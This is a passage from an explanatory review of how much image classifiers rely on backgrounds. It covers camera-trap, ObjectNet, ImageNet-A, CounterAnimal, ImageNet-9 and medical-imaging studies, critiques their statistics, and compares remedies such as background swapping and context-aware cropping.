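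Some of that remaining penalty may come from the surroundings, since the rectangle still contains some background, such as a bush in front of the animal. Sites also differ in whether their cameras use infrared light or a white flash, and in the distances and angles at which animals pass.

Each site also has its own mix of species. A classifier that has learned to recognise a site can therefore guess which animals usually appear there, as in the hydrant calculation, but this doesn't help at a site it has never seen. More photographs of the same places didn't help much either. With a quarter, half and all of the training images per site, accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. The classifier needed about 10,000 training examples of a class to reach the same error rate at new sites that it reached with 500 at familiar ones.

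A coyote in another patch of the same desert is in an ordinary place for a coyote, even if the background is unfamiliar to the classifier, so this is not quite an out-of-context test. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can fail on an unfamiliar background even when the object belongs there, and any study that moves objects to unusual settings has to allow for this. A low score on cows at the beach could mean that the classifier associates cows with fields, or only that its training images included few beaches.

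The ability to locate animals carried over to new sites better than the ability to name them. The detector Faster R-CNN had a mean average precision of about 77 at familiar sites and 70 to 71 at new ones. This measure is out of 100, and it rises with correct boxes and falls with wrong ones. Cameras usually take several frames in a row, and when Beery and colleagues used the most confident detection in each sequence, the scores were about 85 at familiar sites and 84 to 85 at new ones.

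Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, explain that a classifier's accuracy can collapse in a new region because the backgrounds change and because some species there were not in its training data. They propose running a general animal detector first, then training a local classifier on a small number of labelled images. *WildIng* (2026), which tests models on the African savanna and the American Southwest, also relies on a detector for its African images. It uses only crops that contain a single animal and have a detection confidence above 0.7. The test therefore leaves out animals that the detector missed and measures how well a model names animals the detector has already found.

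Leaving out the empty frames also discards a good natural control. Wind and rising heat trigger camera traps too, so the same camera photographs a place with and without an animal, often minutes apart. Few other unedited photographs come so close to filling both rows of the hydrant table. Beery and colleagues included empty frames in one experiment, but the error rate in the first row of the table pools them with the animals. Neither that rate nor the nearly identical one without the empty frames shows how often the classifier reported an animal that wasn't there.

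### Household objects in random rooms

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph objects in assigned positions in their own homes, whereas camera traps in different places record whichever animals happen to pass. A phone app randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and showed an animated box to indicate the pose. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs taken by 5,982 workers. These cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most classifiers of the time were trained.

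Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the classes the two datasets share. In a preliminary check, seven annotators correctly named about 95% of the objects in the ObjectNet photographs.

Barbu and colleagues estimate that background changes accuracy by 15 points, rotation by 20 and viewpoint by 15. To get these figures, they calculated the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-152, for each class in each condition. They sorted the conditions within each class from best to worst, averaged the accuracy at each rank over the classes, and compared the top rank with the bottom.

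Sorting the rooms by accuracy creates a gap between the best and the worst even if the room makes no difference. There are about 160 photographs per class, or 40 per room, and ResNet-152 got 29% right. With samples this small, and allowing for some classes being much easier than others, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 13 points across four rooms, hardly less than the 15 points reported for background.

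The sorted figure also doesn't account for which room suits the object. A frying pan recognized best in bedrooms counts the same as one recognized best in kitchens. Each photograph is labeled with its room, so a more direct test would compare accuracy in each object's usual room with accuracy in the other three. Barbu and colleagues add that accuracy mostly recovers if one keeps only the conditions with the best results, but choosing conditions by their results raises accuracy whatever the cause.

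In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021), Ali Borji removed most of the background. He drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave the classifiers only the contents of the boxes. He argues that the original comparison was unfair because an ImageNet photograph usually shows one object close up, while an ObjectNet photograph often shows a cluttered room. A classifier gets no credit for naming the microwave behind the banana, even though the microwave is there.

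Cropping raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points compared with the published scores, which left a drop of 25 to 35 points. The gain was 20 to 30 points when Borji ran his own code on both the full and the cropped images, but his scores on the full images were lower than the published ones, so there was more room for improvement. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

On the published scores, cropping recovers roughly a quarter to a third of the drop. Misleading context could account for more or less than that, because cropping not only removes the background but also removes other objects that the classifier might name and enlarges the target, since the classifier receives every image at the same size. The enlargement alone could explain much of the gain for small objects. But cropping also removes helpful surroundings, so the gain understates the harm done by misleading ones.

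Most of the drop remains even when the object fills the frame. Rotation, viewpoint and unusual examples of a class are obvious possible causes. Borji also looked through the photographs and found that many are hard for people too. This need not contradict the 95% figure, since 5% of 50,000 photographs is still 2,500.

### Photographs kept because a classifier failed

ObjectNet's designers chose the conditions before they knew how any classifier would perform, whereas other collections are built from photographs that classifiers got wrong. One of these is ImageNet-A, the set of natural adversarial examples described earlier, which contains 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. Because of how they were filtered, these photographs are far from typical.

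Hendrycks and colleagues used two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 and gave each of them ten crops of every photograph. They deleted a photograph if any crop produced the right answer, or if either version gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Next they made a shortlist in which no single confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, appeared more than 15 times. Finally they picked clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, the numbers went like this:

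| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 81,413 |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| After limiting repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| After selection by hand | 80 |

The filter let through 11% of the photographs, and one in a thousand ended up in the final set, ImageNet-A. Classifiers usually get 90% or more right on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% right on ImageNet-A.

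Selecting photographs that one model gets wrong biases comparisons against that model. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, and 500 of those photographs are the same. If we keep only the photographs that classifier A got wrong, A has an error rate of 100% and B has one of 50%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Filtering with B instead would reverse the ranking. Both error rates are also far above the 10% they have on the full set.

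Models that differ more from the one used as the filter share fewer of its failures. By 2021, the best result Hendrycks and colleagues reported for DeiT, a type of network that works quite differently from ResNet-50, was 28.2%. Some of that improvement is real progress, but some may be because nobody had filtered out the photographs DeiT classified correctly.

Choosing photographs that classifiers get wrong doesn't isolate the effect of context either. Among tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues saw classifiers associate snow with shovels, feeders with hummingbirds, wood with nails, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys and dumpsters with garbage trucks. They also saw errors that came from colour and texture, or from stretching a category too far, such as taking thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. The label for a swimming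 alligator changed from one picture to the next between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how many errors came from each cause.

Further training on 80% of ImageNet-A produced no clear improvement on the other 20%. That would be surprising if most failures came from a few misleading backgrounds per class, although about 30 photographs per class is not much to learn from. Training first on a large collection of scenes didn't help either, and the resulting classifier had an accuracy of 1.6%.

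*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that the accuracy of one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, fell by 69.1% on baby pacifiers when no baby was in the picture. The researchers found this case by measuring the effect of many features on many classes and looking for the largest differences. It shows how strongly a model can depend on context, but the effect on a typical class will be much smaller.

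### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

CounterAnimal selects photographs by model failure to test the effect of background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They threw out unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds of the rest, for example as snow, grass, water or sky. Then they ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

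| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Human hand | 17.0% |

Later users often describe the groups as typical and untypical surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, which tests ways of steering a model's internal representation of images, calls them "common" and "uncommon". But Wang and colleagues sorted the backgrounds by a model's accuracy, not by how often the animal appears there. A vulture in a tree isn't particularly unusual, though a polar bear on grass is. The background also varies with what the animal is doing. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, and a vulture in a tree has its wings folded. Changing only the background of a single photograph would remove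 this problem, which unedited photographs can't avoid.

The five-point threshold is also low. With around 150 photographs per animal in each group, the difference between two backgrounds has a standard error of more than five points, and picking the best and worst of several backgrounds widens the gap. The CLIP model used for the sorting dropped by an average of 30.2 points, which is far too much to be chance, but selection must have added to it. Versions of the same network trained on three other image collections dropped by 22 to 24 points.

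Wang and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models. The sorting favours that result, since CLIP's errors defined the hard group. Accuracy matters too, because better models of both types tend to have smaller drops. Comparing models with about the same accuracy on the easy group gives a less dramatic picture:

| Model | Trained on | Easy | Hard | Drop |
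|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 74.4% | 56.1% | 18.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

The CLIP model has the smaller drop in the first pair, but its drop is larger by four points and two points in the other two. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold after adjusting for overall accuracy, and the trend does support them, but the advantage of ImageNet training is much smaller than the 30-point figure suggests. Every model they tested did worse on the hard group. This could be because all of them relied on the background, or because the hard photographs were harder for other reasons.

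Two studies from 2025 tried to separate these explanations. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the animal automatically, placed it on plain grey and enlarged it. If the background caused the whole difference between the groups, this should have eliminated the difference, but for a large CLIP model it shrank only from 15.0 points to 8.5. Their method tried several cut-out regions for each photograph and used the one that gave the correct label the highest probability. Choosing the region without knowing the correct label made little change to the result, leaving a difference of 8.8 points.

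They also report a much smaller drop for AlphaCLIP, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That model receives the animal's outline in addition to the background, so the grey-background result is the better test. That result implies that the surroundings account for a little over two fifths of the difference and more than half comes from the animals themselves, including their pose, blur and partly hidden bodies.

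Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) attribute far less to the background in *Concept Regions Matter*. For each photograph that a CLIP model got wrong, they blocked groups of similar patches one at a time and measured how much the match with the wrong label weakened, which showed which patches supported that label. If those patches lay mostly outside the animal, they counted the error as driven by the background. The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the background drove only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% on hard ones. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, which explains roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah.

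The two results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Suppose a model labels a polar bear on grass as another kind of bear. The evidence for the wrong label comes from the animal's body, so Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals. Yet the model might have given the right answer if the background had been snow. In that case, it went wrong because it lacked the usual help from the background, not because the grass misled it. Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background from both groups, which takes that help away from the easy photographs as well, so their estimate includes this effect. Their estimate is the better guide to how much the setting matters, although they used a larger model and their crops also changed the size of the animal.

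Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a model can reach a correct answer by relying on the background. In one photograph, CLIP correctly named a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, because of the surrounding water. An accuracy score counts this as a success. Only a picture of the stream without the bird would show whether CLIP would still name the bird.

### Photographs without the object

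Collections of unedited photographs rarely include misplaced objects or empty scenes. ImageNet-O is related, since it contains only things that a classifier has no correct label for. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from 2,000 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, choosing ones that ResNet-50 confidently gave one of the 1,000 labels. They then tested whether classifiers are less confident about these photographs than about ordinary ones. On a scale where guessing gives about 16.7 and perfect separation gives 100, ResNet-50 scored 16.2 and the larger DeiT model scored 24.8.

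Most of these false positives differ from the kind a context-only test is designed to detect, because the photographs show an unfamiliar object rather than an empty scene. Many of the objects resemble a known class. For example, a classifier may label a *Tyrannosaurus* "triceratops" because of how the animal looks. As with ImageNet-A, the filter guarantees that the classifier used to build the set does badly on it.

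*From What to How* (2025) comes closer to a context-only test. It compares photographs of an object with distractors, which contain something the model associates with the object but not the object itself. The researchers found some of these associations by looking for internal components of CLIP that contributed more than expected to confident predictions, and took 50 others from earlier work on ImageNet. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of the object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen distractor. Because this measure doesn't depend on a threshold for saying "present", a model can't pass by always answering "no".

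Larger CLIP models consistently did better at separating photographs that contain the object from distractors that don't, and CLIP did better than simple classifiers trained on fixed image features. The measure doesn't show how often a model in use would report an absent object, because that depends on the threshold. The researchers found some of the distractors by searching for CLIP's failures, so the scores probably make CLIP look worse than it would on empty scenes chosen without regard to its mistakes.

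## Image classifiers given the object or the background separately

Unedited photographs rarely come in pairs that differ only in the object or only in the background, but researchers can split a photograph and give a classifier one part at a time. They can train a network on backgrounds and test it on new ones to measure how much the backgrounds in a dataset reveal about the labels. To measure how much of that information an ordinary network uses, they can train a network on whole photographs and test it on backgrounds alone. An ordinary network may ignore clues that a network trained on backgrounds picks up, so the first experiment alone is not evidence that ordinary networks rely on context.

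### How much label information backgrounds contain

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) ran both experiments on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. ImageNet has boxes around the labelled objects for 544,539 of the 1.28 million training images and all 50,000 test images. To get objects without backgrounds, Zhu and colleagues cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle containing all its boxes and blacked out the space between them. To get backgrounds without objects, they blacked out the boxes and kept the rest. They dropped training images that were more than half blacked out, which left 289,031, but kept all the test images, even the nearly black ones.

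They trained AlexNet, a network from 2012, on each kind of image and tested each version on all three kinds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 0.1%.

| Trained on | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2 | 50.7 | 3.8 |
| Objects | 33.4 | 60.8 | 1.4 |
| Backgrounds | 4.3 | 1.7 | 14.4 |

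The backgrounds contained enough information for 14.4% correct answers, but the ordinarily trained network got only 3.8% right on the same pictures. The 3.8% may understate how much that network uses backgrounds, because its training images had no black rectangles and the rectangle itself may have caused errors. The network trained and tested on objects did slightly better than the one trained and tested on whole photographs, despite having fewer than half as many training images. Having the object already located seems to have helped more, on average, than losing the background hurt.

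Zhu and colleagues also tested people, after merging the 1,000 classes into 127 to make them easier to remember. Volunteers who knew the classes spent about two minutes on each picture and gave their five best guesses. Their first guess was right for 18.4% of the backgrounds, compared with 41.7% for the network trained on backgrounds. For objects, the figures were 81.3% for people and 75.3% for the network trained on objects.

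This comparison can't establish the paper's conclusion that networks put more emphasis on context than people do, because the network was trained on 289,031 pictures containing only background and had nothing else to learn from. People learn from whole scenes, so they should be compared with the ordinarily trained network, but the paper gives no score for that network on the backgrounds of the 127 classes. The result does show that backgrounds contain regularities that people fail to use even with two minutes to think. People's lead on objects is less certain, since six points is a small difference when each volunteer test used only a few hundred pictures.

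### Medical images with the diseased part covered

Water behind a bird is a reasonable clue to what kind of bird it is, but a picture of skin with the lesion covered should contain little evidence of whether the lesion is cancerous. If a network trained on such pictures still classifies the lesions well, the dataset probably contains clues unrelated to the disease.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tried this with 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images. They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, then used a black rectangle to hide its border, and finally a black square at least 250 pixels wide, in images 299 pixels wide, to hide its size as well. They trained and tested a new network at each step. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion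 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A network trained on blank images scored 50%, which is chance.

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images.

| Lesion | AUC with the real surroundings | AUC with average surroundings |
|---|---|---|
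| Visible | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Black along its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Under a black rectangle | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Under a square covering about 70% of the image | 71.1% | 59.8% |

With most of the picture covered, the network still reached 71.1%. In an earlier study, 157 German dermatologists scored 67% on 100 uncovered images from the same archive. The two sets of images differed, so the network didn't strictly beat the dermatologists, but its score shouldn't be close to theirs when the lesion is covered.

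The results in the right-hand column suggest that the covers themselves helped the network classify the lesions. With the lesion blacked out and the surroundings replaced by an average, a picture contained little except the shape, size and position of the cover. The network still scored 72.7% with the outline, 67.0% with the rectangle and 59.8% with the square. Melanomas are usually larger than benign lesions, and Bissoto and colleagues used a bigger cover whenever a lesion didn't fit under the square. The square could therefore account for about 10 of the 21 points by which the network beat chance when the surroundings were visible, and the surroundings for the other 11.

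To find out what was in those surroundings, Bissoto and colleagues marked seven kinds of artefact in the images, including rulers, ink marks, hair, gel bubbles and dark corners. Each correlated only weakly with malignancy. The researchers think the main causes are more likely to be differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to see, though a network might combine several weak clues. They also acknowledge that the skin around a lesion may hold real medical information. A network trained on ISIC images with the square scored 71.5% on a second collection, but this could mean either that both collections share a bias or that the skin is informative.

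The fault is clearer in early research on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Most studies took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from elsewhere, so a network could do well by recognising the collection. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet to identify which of four collections the image came from. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of collections.

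They then trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from non-COVID images, still without the lungs, and tested it with non-COVID images from a collection it hadn't seen. The AUC fell to 0.68 or 0.62 with two of the collections and to about 0.4 with the third, which consisted of X-rays of children. These probably looked even less like the other non-COVID X-rays than the COVID-19 images did.

One study that Maguolo and Nanni cite reported 98% accuracy using 50 COVID-19 images and 50 healthy images from the children's collection. AlexNet could tell those two collections apart with an AUC of 0.99 from images that didn't show the lungs. The earlier network's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it used the lungs, though it may have. Another group, which collected its own images and avoided this problem, reported an AUC of 0.80.

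### Ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, examined how much classifiers trained on whole photographs use backgrounds. They created ImageNet-9 by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish). The test set has 450 photographs per class. They made seven altered versions of the test set, locating each object with either its existing bounding box or an algorithm that traces its outline. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of whole photographs from the same classes. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

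| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From a photograph of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a photograph of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | From the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black along its outline | Unchanged | 55.8% |
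| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Otherwise unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Under a black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |

The most useful comparison is between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Both contain pasted objects with the same rough edges, so the 14.3-point difference in accuracy comes from the class of the background. The difference between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand is larger, at 20.7 points, because it also includes the effect of pasting. Accuracy was 18.7 points lower on Mixed-Next, where the background always came from a wrong class, than on Mixed-Same.

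Across five networks trained on the nine classes, the difference in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points. For five networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training data could explain the smaller difference. Finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points and more data hardly changed it, so they leave the question open.

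ImageNet-9 also allows a comparison of how much information backgrounds contain with how much of it a network uses. With equal numbers of training images, a network trained on the strip-covered backgrounds scored 50.3% on new ones, and a network trained on whole photographs scored 40.5%. The network trained on whole photographs had picked up most of the available information, a much larger share than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The black rectangle partly explains the difference. With rectangles in place of strips, the same network's accuracy fell to 32.9%, while a network trained on such images scored 54.3%. The nine broad classes probably matter too, since water is a good clue to "fish" but a poor one to a particular species.

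#### The most misleading background

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The most misleading insect background made the classifier label up to 52% of objects from other classes as "insect".

The 87.5% figure is the share of objects that the classifier got wrong on at least one of the many backgrounds tried, not its error rate. A long search can make this share high even when failures are rare. If each of 450 backgrounds had an independent 1% chance of fooling the classifier, about 99% of objects would fail at least once. With a background picked at random, the classifier in the table was right three times out of four. The search matters when an attacker can choose the background, or when a camera points at one bad background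 all day.

Backgrounds misled the classifier much less often in unaltered photographs. For each photograph, Xiao and colleagues compared the classifier's answers to the whole picture, to the background alone and to the object on a random background. In about 35% of cases, the classifier was right about the whole picture but wrong about the object on a random background, which they interpret to mean that it needed the original background. The original background appeared to cause the error in only 3% of cases. The 35% is too high an estimate of how often the classifier needed the original background, because the same network's accuracy fell by 12 points even when they pasted objects onto backgrounds of the right class. Still, the background helps far more often than it harms in photographs like those in ImageNet.

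#### Better classifiers use backgrounds more and need them less

More accurate classifiers named the missing object from the background more often, and they lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) found the same two trends in 32 networks. They covered the objects in 31,801 ImageNet photographs with white patches. ResNet-18, which scored 74.3% on the unaltered photographs, still named 0.9% of the covered objects, while the best network, which scored 87.4%, named 5.9%. When the researchers instead kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture, the more accurate networks lost less accuracy.

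Some of the rise from 0.9% to 5.9% may come from objects left visible in the pictures rather than from the backgrounds. Sehwag and colleagues point out that the boxes miss some objects, such as a few of the ants in a picture of many, and a better network is more likely to spot an ant that the patch didn't cover. But Xiao and colleagues saw the same trend after manually removing test pictures with leftover objects.

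A better network can get more information from a background without an object and still be less influenced by the background when the object is in view, because it also gets more information from the object. As in the hydrant calculation, strong evidence from the object outweighs the setting. A network's score on backgrounds alone is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on them.

### How masks reveal the missing object

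Blacking out an object along its outline leaves its silhouette, so a black shape with wings above a pond is still recognisably a bird. On ImageNet-9, the network in the table scored 55.8% when the silhouette was visible and 34.0% when a rectangle hid it. Networks trained on the altered images scored 70.9% with silhouettes and 54.3% with rectangles.

Rectangles reveal less, but their size and proportions are still informative. Xiao and colleagues checked this with a network trained only on objects against black, so it could not have learned about backgrounds. It still scored about 23% on the background-only images, roughly twice the rate for guessing. Covering the rectangle with strips of background did not remove this clue, perhaps because the repeated pattern shows where the object was. They did not fill the gap with a generative model, because a model that has learned that insects sit on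 flowers might add an insect.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, report an extreme case. They trained separate classifiers on whole photographs and on photographs with the object masked along its outline, using 15 ImageNet classes with strong links to their surroundings. The classifier without the object scored 97.8%, slightly more than the 97.3% for whole photographs. The masked photographs contained no extra background, so the mask probably helped by marking the object's position and shape, as Janouskova and colleagues suggest. The whole photographs had no such marking.

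### Why a label for an empty scene is not a detection

A classifier that must label an empty pond may be as confident of "fish" as it was when the fish was there. Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. Only the differences between scores affect the result. Suppose that "fish", "bird" and "reptile" score 9, 6 and 5 for a photograph of a fish, and 4, 1 and 0 for the same photograph with the fish removed. Every score is 5 lower, but the probability of "fish" is 94% both times.

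The 43.6% for backgrounds in ImageNet-9 is how often the classifier names the removed object from the background alone. It is not a false-positive rate. The classifier must name an object even though none is present, so every classifier would have a false-positive rate of 100%. A detector can return no box, so a box labelled "fish" on an empty pond is a real false positive.

The choice of labels can also change how much a classifier seems to use backgrounds. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 370 belong to the nine groups. Unlike a network trained on the nine groups, a network trained on all 1,000 classes can give an empty shore a label outside those groups. The networks trained on 1,000 classes got only 12 to 21% of the strip-covered backgrounds right, which may be partly because they had more wrong answers to choose from.

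### Suppressing the background or keeping it

Classifiers can be trained on objects with random backgrounds so that backgrounds mislead them less. Xiao and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 53.6% to 71.5% but lowered it on unaltered photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of that loss came from training on pasted pictures, because a network trained on Mixed-Same, where the background still matched the object, scored only 75.0% on unaltered photographs. Removing the background clue lowered accuracy by only about two more points.

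#### Training with swapped backgrounds

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates this remedy with a method called AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer first mark which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the object in each of a few hundred images. A small network learns from these labels to separate object from background in the rest of the training set, and a second network fills the holes left in the backgrounds. During training, the method resizes, rotates and shifts each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The finished classifier takes ordinary whole images and needs no extra steps.

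Roder and Schweighofer's main test is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 240 show a bird in the wrong setting. They trained classifiers with and without these 240 images and reported overall accuracy and the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and setting. Deep feature reweighting, one of the methods they compared, retrains the last layer of a network on a balanced selection of images. Chang and colleagues' method also alters the training images but requires exact outlines for all of them.

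| Training method | With exceptions: worst group / overall | Without exceptions: worst group / overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% / 93.6% | 33.4% / 68.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7% / 94.3% | 15.1% / 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% / 95.7% | 79.1% / 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% / 95.0% | 92.2% / 95.1% |

Balancing the training images works only if they include some objects on unusual backgrounds. AutoBackSwap creates such images itself, so its accuracy hardly drops when the training set has no real ones. The pasted pictures don't need to look natural. Filling the hole where each bird was cut out with the picture's average colour, instead of using a network, lowered accuracy in the worst group by only about two points. Leaving pieces of the bird in the background lowered it much more.

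In a test on four types of vehicle in computer-generated scenes, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dogs in various landscapes, it had the best score among the trained methods in nine of 12 comparisons. CLIP did better in several of these comparisons without training on the dataset. Roder and Schweighofer suggest this is because dogs are common in CLIP's training data and their breeds are not strongly linked to particular landscapes in that data. On Waterbirds, however, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was only 31.5%.

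All three datasets break the link between object and background in the test images, so a method loses no useful information by ignoring the background. The Waterbirds test images are also pasted together, so AutoBackSwap may avoid the drop in accuracy that Xiao and colleagues saw when they trained on pasted images and tested on real photographs. A test on ordinary photographs with helpful backgrounds would show any accuracy lost either way. The experiments also don't cover empty scenes, for which the Waterbirds classifier would still have to output "waterbird" or "landbird".

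#### Combining the object with the whole photograph

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against discarding the background. They object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background a spurious correlation, since the background may be the best evidence when the object is partly hidden or hard to distinguish from similar objects. Their system, RCOR, runs a classifier on the whole photograph and again on crops of likely objects.

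A detector proposes the crops and scores how much each one looks like a complete object of any kind. RCOR multiplies this score by the classifier's confidence in its label for the crop and picks the crop with the highest product. It then multiplies the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole photograph by the highest object score in the picture. RCOR compares this product with the chosen crop's and returns the label with the larger one. It does not require retraining the classifier.

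The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and for SigLIP2, which matches images with text as CLIP does. Hard ImageNet contains the 15 classes whose objects are strongly linked to their surroundings.

| Test set | ConvNeXt: whole / crop / combined | SigLIP2: whole / crop / combined |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 / 82.2 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 77.2 / 82.4 |
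| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 / 76.4 / 81.3 | 74.4 / 57.3 / 73.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 / 39.3 / 37.9 | 60.7 / 59.4 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 / 30.0 / 25.6 | 60.9 / 64.6 / 65.9 |

Cropping greatly improved ConvNeXt's accuracy on the two sets of unusual photographs but lowered it on Hard ImageNet. The combination kept most of the gain and avoided the loss. Cropping lowered SigLIP2's accuracy on three of the four sets, but with the combination, the model scored lower than it did on whole photographs only on Hard ImageNet. On CounterAnimal's hard group, the combination raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 6.1 points and SigLIP2's by 1.9.

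These figures don't isolate the value of context, because the detector sometimes crops the wrong thing. When Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the name of the correct object, the combination outperformed the whole photograph on Hard ImageNet as well, so poor crops caused the earlier shortfall. In their 2024 experiments, which also gave the detector the correct name, a classifier trained on crops scored 85.6% on ImageNet, compared with 82.4% for whole photographs. That advantage is partly unfair, because the name tells the detector which of several objects to crop.

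The gains on unusual photographs have a similar problem, since cropping also enlarges the object. When Janouskova and colleagues cropped each picture to its center, ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 25.7% to 37.5%, nearly matching the gain from the detector's crops. On ImageNet-A, the same center crop raised accuracy only to 13.8%, so finding the object mattered far more there.

Combining two classifiers' predictions often improves accuracy, even when both classifiers use the same kind of image. The 2024 paper checks for this on a dataset of fungi, where surroundings should help because species grow in particular places. A classifier for whole photographs had an average accuracy of 43.2% across species. Combining it with a classifier for cropped photographs raised this to 48.3%, but combining two classifiers for whole photographs gave 48.5%. The improvement on fungi is therefore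 not evidence that separating object and context helps.

Keeping the whole photograph also means that misleading backgrounds can still cause errors. On Spawrious, a ConvNeXt trained on whole images got 37.9% right and one trained on crops got 94.3%. The combination scored 83.0%, because RCOR uses the more confident prediction and a network that has learned a false link can be very confident. On Waterbirds, RCOR's worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, close to AutoBackSwap's 93.0%, but Janouskova and colleagues used a corrected version of the dataset on which ordinary training already reached 88.5%.

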